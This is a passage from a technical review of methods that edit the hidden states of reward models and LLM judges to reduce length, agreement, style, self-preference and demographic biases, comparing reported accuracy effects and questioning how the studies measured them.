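In every model, the help rate fell by more than the cave rate. After the edit, all five help rates were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a correct suggestion barely helped. Most of the harmful agreement remained. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong users more often (89% of the time, up from 76%) and right ones far less often (28%, down from 96%).

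Whether such an edit lowers overall accuracy depends on how often users are right. Suppose a reward model answers 80% of questions correctly on its own and half of all suggestions are right. Counting only the two cases in the table, Skywork-Qwen-8B would gain 0.8 × 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.0 points from following fewer wrong suggestions and lose 0.2 × 0.5 × 18.0 = 1.8 points from following fewer correct ones. If 80% of suggestions were right, it would gain 1.2 points and lose 2.9. AllenAI-Llama-8B would lose more than it gained at either rate.

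### General accuracy and the 5-point margin

The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit. It was 69.3% after the length edit, after the position edit, and after all edits combined, and 70.1% after the uncertainty edit. All four passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

Fein and colleagues chose this margin because the five best models on the benchmark's leaderboard lie within about 5 points of each other. A reward model could therefore fall from first place to fifth and still pass. A margin this wide may be acceptable for removing obviously bad answers, but it is too loose for someone choosing between leading models.

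The average also hides differences between the models. The table gives each model's accuracy before editing, in percent, and the change after each edit, in percentage points.

| Reward model | No edit | Length | Position | Uncertainty | Confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
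| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.8 |

DeBERTa's result is weak evidence about collateral damage because the model barely distinguished good answers from bad ones before the edits. Its average score was only 0.005 higher for good answers than for bad ones, which is within the margin of error. Excluding DeBERTa, average accuracy falls from 81.1% to 80.5% after the length edit and to 80.1% after all edits combined.

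The two strongest models lost at most half a point. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points to the length edit. Its p-value against the 5-point margin is between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a standard error of 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the true loss could be as large as about 3.5 to 4 points. This model also has the largest length penalty of the newer four, so it could benefit most from the edit.

RewardBench 2 did not detect the damage to the model's judgment of stated confidence. The full-strength confidence edit cut Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation between rewarded confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13, but left its benchmark accuracy at 89.4%. Few of the benchmark's comparisons can depend on an explicit confidence label, so a model can lose the ability to judge stated confidence without losing accuracy on the benchmark.

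Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score gaps. In one Skywork model, the uncertainty edit shrank the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. A training run that used these scores as its reward would get a much weaker signal unless its developers rescaled them.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

Developers often use a reward model to choose the best of N generated answers. This is a harder test of a length edit than a fixed benchmark, because one of many candidate answers is more likely to exploit the model's bias. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small Llama model and used each reward model to select one, before and after the edit.

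On 807 mathematics problems, the models' average accuracy in picking the correct answer rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The improvement came entirely from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, or about two problems. These four had little length bias to remove here, and the correlation between their scores and length was never stronger than 0.03 among answers to the same question.

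For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, the researchers fitted new directions from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts. Unlike the earlier examples, these answers can differ in quality as well as length. Erasing the new directions reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 on 512 other prompts. In a length-adjusted comparison, an LLM judge preferred the answers picked by the edited models to those picked by the unedited models in four cases out of five, with win rates of 51.5 to 54.4%.

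AllenAI-Llama-8B was the exception, at 46.2%. Its correlation with length moved from −0.06 to almost zero, as intended, but its picks got significantly worse. Perhaps its mild preference for shorter answers had helped it pick better ones, and the new direction removed that signal too.

The same test shows why the correlation with length should be measured within each prompt. An earlier method estimates the effect of length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. This cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the correlation within prompts was 0.12, slightly stronger than without the correction. The pooled figure was misleading because best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt.

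### Does each bias have one direction?

Fein and colleagues divide reward-model biases into simple ones, which a linear edit can reduce, and complex ones, which resist it. They class length, uncertainty and position as simple, and agreement and a bias towards particular models' writing styles as complex. They measured the style bias by correlating reward scores with how typical a text is of a given language model. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.37.

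To check whether one direction captures each bias, they ran one round of iterative nullspace projection. If it does, a second classifier trained after the projection should do no better than guessing, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5.

| Bias | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
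| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Uncertainty and position fit the account well, as does length in most of the models. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the second classifier still scored 0.77 on length, so that model encodes length along several directions.

The evidence for the complex group is weaker. The style results look much like those for position, which suggests that one direction also captures most of the linear information about style. Projecting out that direction might still fail to help, for instance if it also carries information about quality, but this test doesn't show that.

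Unlike the other classifiers, the agreement classifiers had to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, and they mostly failed. Because a linear classifier has trouble distinguishing the two, the edit could not remove harmful agreement while keeping helpful agreement. These results do not rule out a direction for agreement itself.

### Editing features and neurons

A difference of means contains everything that changes on average with the cue. Two newer methods try to be more precise by changing only selected components of a model.

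*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Here each layer's dictionary has 131,072 features, of which only a few dozen are active at once. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, and copies with the same wording but no formatting. They set to zero the ten features that differed most strongly and consistently between the two versions. The autoencoder then turned the remaining features back into a hidden state, which replaced the original.

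On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the richer style, the edit raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where the better answer has the richer style, as expected when a model relies less on style. On normal pairs, where the styles match, accuracy fell in all six models, by an average of 1.0 point. Relying less on style cannot explain this drop, so it probably reflects slight unintended damage from the edit. Some of that damage may come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the hidden state, which alters scores even when no feature is set to zero.

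Sun and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is necessary. When they instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the hidden states, overall accuracy collapsed to between 48 and 60%. They attribute the collapse to the entanglement of formatting with quality, but their procedure may have caused much of it. They subtracted a separate difference at each edited layer. Because a hidden state is a running sum, the difference at one layer still includes those from earlier layers, so the edit removes the same component repeatedly. After the edit, one Skywork model scored 20.8% on easy pairs and 81.5% on hard ones, meaning that its preference for formatting had become a strong preference against it. A fairer comparison would use a single projection, which caused no such collapse in Fein and colleagues' experiments.

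The method also depends on the data used to find the features. In the same Skywork model, accuracy on hard pairs rose by 1.4 points with 100 example pairs, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. Features found in that model raised accuracy on hard pairs in all five other models, but in one of them, Tulu, accuracy on normal pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Reward models built on the same language model may therefore share a formatting feature but use it differently.

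*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons, which are single entries in the vectors computed inside a layer. CIRM targets five cues at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the question. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each cue and fixes them at their median values, so two answers can no longer differ in them. It changed 1.7% of the neurons in the 2-billion-parameter GRM and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX.

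The researchers found these neurons using 500 ordinary benchmark items and did not hold answer quality fixed. If longer answers in the sample were better, a neuron that tracks quality would also correlate with length, and CIRM could silence it.

The edit made one of the five biases worse. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.6% in GRM and from 75.6% to 74.9% in FsfairX. On pairs where the better answer had more paragraphs, accuracy rose slightly in both models, so both came to rely more on the number of paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different cues interfere with each other. The benefits were small. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, both models improved by less than 0.1 points, probably because one judgment changed in each.

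A much simpler correction, a length penalty that subtracts 0.001 points from the score for every character in the answer, gave higher overall accuracy on RM-Bench than CIRM in both models. CIRM did better when the researchers used each reward model to label answers and trained language models on the labels. The length penalty made the trained models' answers shorter and lowered their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo by 3 to 7 points in all four experiments. CIRM raised the win rate in three of the four, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. However, an LLM judged these comparisons, and LLM judges often favor longer answers.

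### Retraining on reweighted data

Developers who can retrain a reward model can also change how much each training example counts. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 preference pairs, then gave every pair a new weight and trained the model again.

They based the weights on susceptibilities, which estimate how a benchmark result would respond if one training pair counted for more. To estimate them, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded which losses rose and fell together. If the loss on a training pair tends to fall along with the loss on RM-Bench's hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The weights are

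ρ = 1 + α χ⁺ d,

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, with one row for each benchmark loss and one column for each training pair. The vector d lists the desired changes in the benchmark losses, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which finds the smallest reweighting that should produce those changes, and α sets the strength. The target asked for a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower one on hard pairs. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

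The table compares the changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in points. The methods started from different reward models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| CIRM, GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| CIRM, FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Length penalty, GRM | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
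| Length penalty, FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Reweighting, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |

Reweighting with a separate target for each of the three splits produced the largest gain on hard pairs but an equally large loss on easy ones, so it shifted the model's preference without improving its judgment. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points, about as much as it did for AllenAI-Llama-8B after the length edit.

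The largest single loss was on safe requests that merely sound dangerous, where accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. Length was a legitimate signal in these pairs, but reweighting against it had cut their average weight to 0.27, which weakened the evidence that needless refusals are bad. When the researchers restored these weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0% with no loss on hard pairs overall.

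With fifteen targets, one for each split in each of five subject areas, the model kept its accuracy on such requests and improved overall on RM-Bench, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The researchers built the targets from RM-Bench losses and then tested on RM-Bench, so the fifteen-target version may partly have fitted that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they also consulted it when choosing their settings.

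Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, whereas SteerRM needs no training. The resulting weights can be reused within a model family. They raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes another way to retrain: after discovering a bias, developers add its cue to rejected answers and fine-tune the model on the new pairs. Too much of this training could teach the model to penalise the cue, because developers add it only to rejected answers.

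Better training data can improve accuracy on hard pairs without the usual loss on easy ones. Skywork-Llama-8B comes from a series whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from 40 million. Wang and colleagues list its RM-Bench scores as 97.0% on easy pairs, 95.0% on normal pairs and 86.5% on hard pairs, far above those of any edited model in the table. But the same model's accuracy fell by 27 points when correct answers were hedged, and RM-Bench does not vary hedging.

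## Results on LLM judges

Researchers have reduced several biases of LLM judges by editing their hidden states, but have rarely compared the edited judges' verdicts with correct ones. Only one of the three main studies counted the good verdicts that its edit reversed, and there were many.

### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference from Llama-3.1-8B. The model compared one-sentence summaries of news articles, one by itself and one by GPT-3.5. The researchers took the majority verdict of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) as correct and sorted Llama's votes into three kinds:

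- unjustified self-preference, where Llama chose its own summary and the panel preferred GPT-3.5's
- justified self-preference, where both chose Llama's summary
- agreement, where both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

They then added a steering vector in the middle layers and recorded how many votes changed. They built the vectors in two ways. The averaged vector is the difference between the mean hidden states for unbiased and biased votes. The optimised vector is trained for 20 steps to make a vote for GPT-3.5's summary more probable and a vote for Llama's less probable. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on the panel's verdicts with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

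The table shows the percentage of votes that each method reversed. An ideal edit would score 100, 0 and 0.

| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Averaged vector, authorship labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

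Two published rows are missing here because their numbers are doubtful. One is for a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference. According to the paper's table, the warning reversed none of the unjustified votes, all of the justified ones and 88% of the agreements. A warning is unlikely to reverse nearly every correct vote and no incorrect ones. The paper defines stability as the share of correct votes that survive an edit, so the 100% and 88% are probably the shares kept, not reversed. The other row, for the optimised vector with labelled authorship (23%, 78% and 83%), looks odd in the same way. The paper's text confirms that the figures for the averaged vectors are reversals.

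### A push against the self

The averaged vector reversed Llama's votes for its own summaries almost regardless of whether they were justified. With authorship hidden, it reversed unjustified votes only 1.1 times as often as justified ones. Suppose that Llama votes for its own summary whenever it rates that summary higher, and that steering subtracts a constant from the gap between the two ratings. Every vote for itself with a gap smaller than the constant would then switch, whether or not it was justified. Better judgment would reverse only the unjustified votes. Fine-tuning came closer to this, reversing unjustified votes about 4.5 times as often as justified ones.

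The optimised vector's training data helps explain the problem. It contained only unjustified votes, so the target was always GPT-3.5's summary, and no example penalised the vector for reversing a justified vote.

The vectors in the table switched Llama's vote to its own summary in between 20 and 50% of agreements, the cases where it already votes for the other summary. A constant push away from its own summary would not change those votes, so the vectors probably also disturbed Llama's judgment in some other way.

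Whether an edit helps overall depends on how common each kind of vote is. Suppose that 20 of 100 votes are unjustified, 40 are justified and 40 are agreements, so 80 match the panel. With authorship hidden, the averaged vector would reduce the number of matches to about 55, while fine-tuning would raise it to about 82. The fine-tuning figure may be too high because the researchers trained on examples of all three kinds and mention no separate test set.

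Barzdukas and colleagues also found that steering moved Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary towards the rate at which the panel chose it. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because a judge that chose its own summary at random, but at the panel's rate, would match that average exactly.

Some loss of justified votes may be unavoidable. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026), five judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, for which human annotators had supplied the correct choices. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose that answer when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference grew, though they had expected it to shrink further, because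 the judge now favored the answer that agreed with its own choice. A judge's vote for its own answer therefore partly reflects which choice it had concluded was correct, and an edit that suppresses such votes discards some of that information.

### The reference panel and order effects

The panel is least reliable on the votes labelled unjustified, which matter most. In a check by Barzdukas and colleagues, people agreed with the panel on 91% of the agreements and 85% of the justified votes, but on only 44% of the votes labelled unjustified. If people had to choose one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama on the other 56%, so reversing nearly all of the votes labelled unjustified would bring Llama closer to the panel but further from human opinion. Some of these votes may also be ordinary mistakes, and a control like the evaluator quality baseline could have separated those from self-preference.

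The researchers showed each pair in both orders and dropped those where the order changed the verdict, but they report that order effects still interfered, especially with the averaged vectors. When authorship is hidden, Llama answers with "1" or "2", so an average over the last few tokens may partly encode which number it gave. Such a vector would push votes towards the first or second position as well as away from an author.

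When authorship was labelled, the prompt instructed Llama to consider its own writing preferences, which encourages the bias the experiment was meant to measure. The steering results come from only one judge, one competitor and one task.

### Seven biases in the hidden states of judges

The study by Xu and colleagues, from July 2026, covers more cues. The researchers took 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and wrote favorable and unfavorable versions of each for seven types of bias:

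- the source, such as a label attributing the answer to GPT-4 or GPT-2
- length
- the claimed opinion of earlier reviewers
- citations, or notes that citations are missing
- tone
- a claim that someone had carefully revised the answer, or that nobody had reviewed it
- the author's social identity.

All seven judges gave the unfavorable versions lower average scores, with drops from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. To check whether the cues changed answer quality, graduate students compared 250 original and altered answers for each of six cues. Their average ratings were within 0.06 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale.

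Xu and colleagues estimated the directions using only answers whose scores had moved by at least two points. Three of their six estimates are based on how the hidden state changes between the original and altered versions of an answer: the mean change, the geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) and the direction along which the changes vary most. The other three are the weight vectors of linear classifiers trained to separate the original answers from altered ones whose hidden states were unusually far from the originals.

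Estimates from the same family were very similar, with cosines of at least 0.91, but cosines between the two families were only 0.55 to 0.65. Probes and averages should differ somewhat, but selection may widen the gap. The classifiers compare all the original answers with a selected group of altered ones, and an answer can only lose two points if its original score was at least 3. The classifier directions may therefore include some information about quality. This affects the other estimates less because they compare each answer with its own altered version.

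No single direction captured a whole bias. In layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction accounted for 39 to 47% of the variation in the changes, and the top five accounted for 83 to 89%. Xu and colleagues therefore describe each bias as occupying three to five dimensions. They steered along only one direction at a time, which may be one reason steering removed only part of the effect.

### What "restored" means

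In the steering experiments from the first section, adding a bias direction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores for clean answers about twice as much as the real cue did. According to the paper, subtracting the direction from answers that had lost points restored fair scores.

"Restored" here means moved back towards the judge's own earlier scores, whether or not those were correct. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores must move to turn one distribution into another. If a cue lowers every score by 2 points, the distance is 2, and raising every score by 1.2 points then reduces it by 60%. The table shows the percentage reduction for three unfavorable cues.

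| Cue | Steering | Steering, held-out answers | Steering, stricter limit on rank order | Rewriting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that citations are missing | 62 | 54 | 42 | 11 |
| Claim that most reviewers disapproved | 61 | 51 | 38 | 9 |
| Note that nobody reviewed the answer | 52 | 45 | 45 | 15 |

For the held-out results, the researchers estimated the direction from four fifths of the answers and applied steering to the remaining fifth. For the last column, a language model rewrote each answer to remove the cue.

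This measure ignores which answer received which score. If three answers that originally scored 8, 5 and 2 instead get 2, 5 and 8, the distance is zero although the order is reversed. The researchers therefore limited the strength of the steering so that at least 93% of outputs were valid scores from 1 to 10 and the rank correlation with the original scores was at least as high as after rewriting. For the claim about disapproving reviewers, the minimum correlation was only 0.56 and steering achieved 0.67, so many answers must still have been out of order. The stricter limit in the table required a correlation of at least 0.85.

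The steering experiments did not measure the judge's original accuracy, and even perfectly restoring its scores would recover only that accuracy. The questions come from benchmarks with known answers, but the steering results, including those in the appendices, compare the judge's scores only with its earlier scores. If the judge originally gave a wrong answer an 8 and the cue lowered the score to 5, returning it to 8 counts as a success. The original scores may also be a poor guide to correctness. The published prompts have a slot for the answer but none for the question, although the paper's definition of a judge's input includes both. If the judge never saw the question, it would have had to grade largely on how the answer read.

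The restoration tests also covered only answers that had lost at least two points. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers those are, and subtracting the direction from every answer could raise the scores of unaffected ones too. Steering only the answers predicted to lose points might avoid this. A linear predictor based on the bias directions identified answers that would lose at least one point with an AUROC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks, but it would still miss some affected answers and flag some unaffected ones. Xu and colleagues present steering as a test of what causes biased scores, not as a debiasing method.

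### Random directions and swapped directions

Two controls tested whether the effect was specific to the bias directions. Edits of equal size along random directions shifted scores by an average of 0.14 to 0.31 points, compared with 0.85 to 3.43 for the bias directions. The size of the edit alone therefore cannot explain the effect.

In the second control, the researchers steered with the direction for a different cue. This shifted scores about 40% as much as the matching direction did, and about three to four times as much as random directions did. Directions for different biases therefore share a component that shifts scores regardless of the cue.

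That shared component might be something several biases have in common, such as a response to any warning label. It might also be part of how the model represents quality, since the judge-circuit study found that models use many of the same components to judge different tasks. If so, erasing it would damage judgment. The controls cannot distinguish these explanations, but measuring how well the component predicts correct answers would help.

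### Race and gender in hiring decisions

A model that screens job applicants is also an LLM judge, but it evaluates résumés instead of answers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had four open models decide which candidates to interview for IT jobs. The models saw about 110 real résumés, each shown with different names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. This made race and gender unrelated to qualifications in the test, so removing them could not discard any legitimate signal.

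The models showed little bias when given a short prompt that told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added details about a real employer, such as Meta's description of its company culture, the models accepted Black candidates more often than white candidates with the same résumé, by up to 12 percentage points, and women more often than men by smaller margins.

The edit applies this formula to every token at every layer:

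h′ = h − (u · h − b) u.

Here u is a unit vector for race or gender, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. The formula is a full-strength projection that sets the component along u to the neutral value b. In early trials, setting the component to zero instead badly impaired the Gemma-3 models.

Karvonen and Marks estimated the directions from a separate set of synthetic prompts. The edit still worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black university. After the edit, the gaps between groups were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 when averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. Gaps could be larger under a single version, one of which left Gemma-3-12B with a gap of 5.4 points between men and women.

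The table shows how the edit changed accuracy on MMLU and the share of candidates accepted, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU | Acceptance, short prompt | Acceptance, prompt with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −3.7 | −0.7 | +13.5 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias. This is plausible for Mistral, where the edit appears to have removed an advantage for Black candidates and had little other effect. Under one instruction, Mistral accepted 30% of white and 44% of Black candidates before the edit, and 30% and 27% after it.

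The explanation does not fit Gemma-3-12B. Under the same instruction, its acceptance rate rose from 43% to 72% for white candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. Removing a preference for one group should not raise acceptance far above both groups' original rates. Under each of the other three instructions, both groups' rates also ended above the higher of the two original rates, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general. In another test, the model was prompted to select roughly the top 10% of candidates for jobs at General Motors. Under one instruction, the edit raised Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rates from 51% and 60% to 80% for both groups.

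This shift did not appear with the short prompt, perhaps because the models already accepted 86 to 95% of candidates there. If few of those decisions were close, a somewhat more lenient model would change few of them. MMLU does not reliably detect changes in acceptance rate either, since Mistral's score fell by only 0.1 points while its acceptance rate fell by 6.8.

At least 13.5% of Gemma-3-12B's decisions changed under the prompt with Meta's details. The study has no independent ratings of which candidates deserved an interview, so it does not show whether these changes were improvements.

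### The missing measurements

All three studies show that changing a few directions can strongly reduce a measured bias, but none shows that the edited judge grades as accurately as the original.

For self-preference, the most direct test would use questions with answer keys and report accuracy on every kind of pair. Barzdukas and colleagues leave out the cases where Llama rejected its own summary although the panel preferred it, which is the error steering creates when it reverses a justified vote for Llama's own summary. The test should also include pairs in which both answers come from other models. An edit that removes only self-preference should leave those verdicts unchanged, so any loss of accuracy there would be unintended damage. Mahbub and Feng used such pairs to check their synonym replacements, which affected judges much more when they were grading their own answers.

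Where no answer key exists, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from two models as a partial substitute. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers out of 10, and the study measured self-preference only on pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge first had to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs that differed by 2.5 points or more, because a judge that guesses would otherwise look unbiased. Both tests could be run on a steered judge. If steering had merely biased the judge against its own answers, it would reject them too often in the evenly matched pairs, while damage to its general judgment would lower its accuracy on the pairs with large score gaps. However, the two scoring models may share biases, and the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.66.

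For the seven biases, the data already exists to compare how well the judge's scores separate correct from incorrect answers in three conditions: without a cue, with a cue, and with a cue after steering. Researchers should also steer the judge when it scores answers without a cue, since a judge in use would receive both kinds.

Hiring decisions have no answer key, but researchers could create one for part of the task by removing a required qualification from a résumé and checking whether the edited model still prefers the complete version. Gemma-3-12B's higher acceptance rate would do little harm if the model still ranked candidates correctly, because an employer could raise the threshold. Changing the threshold would not help if the edit had weakened the model's ability to tell strong candidates from weak ones.
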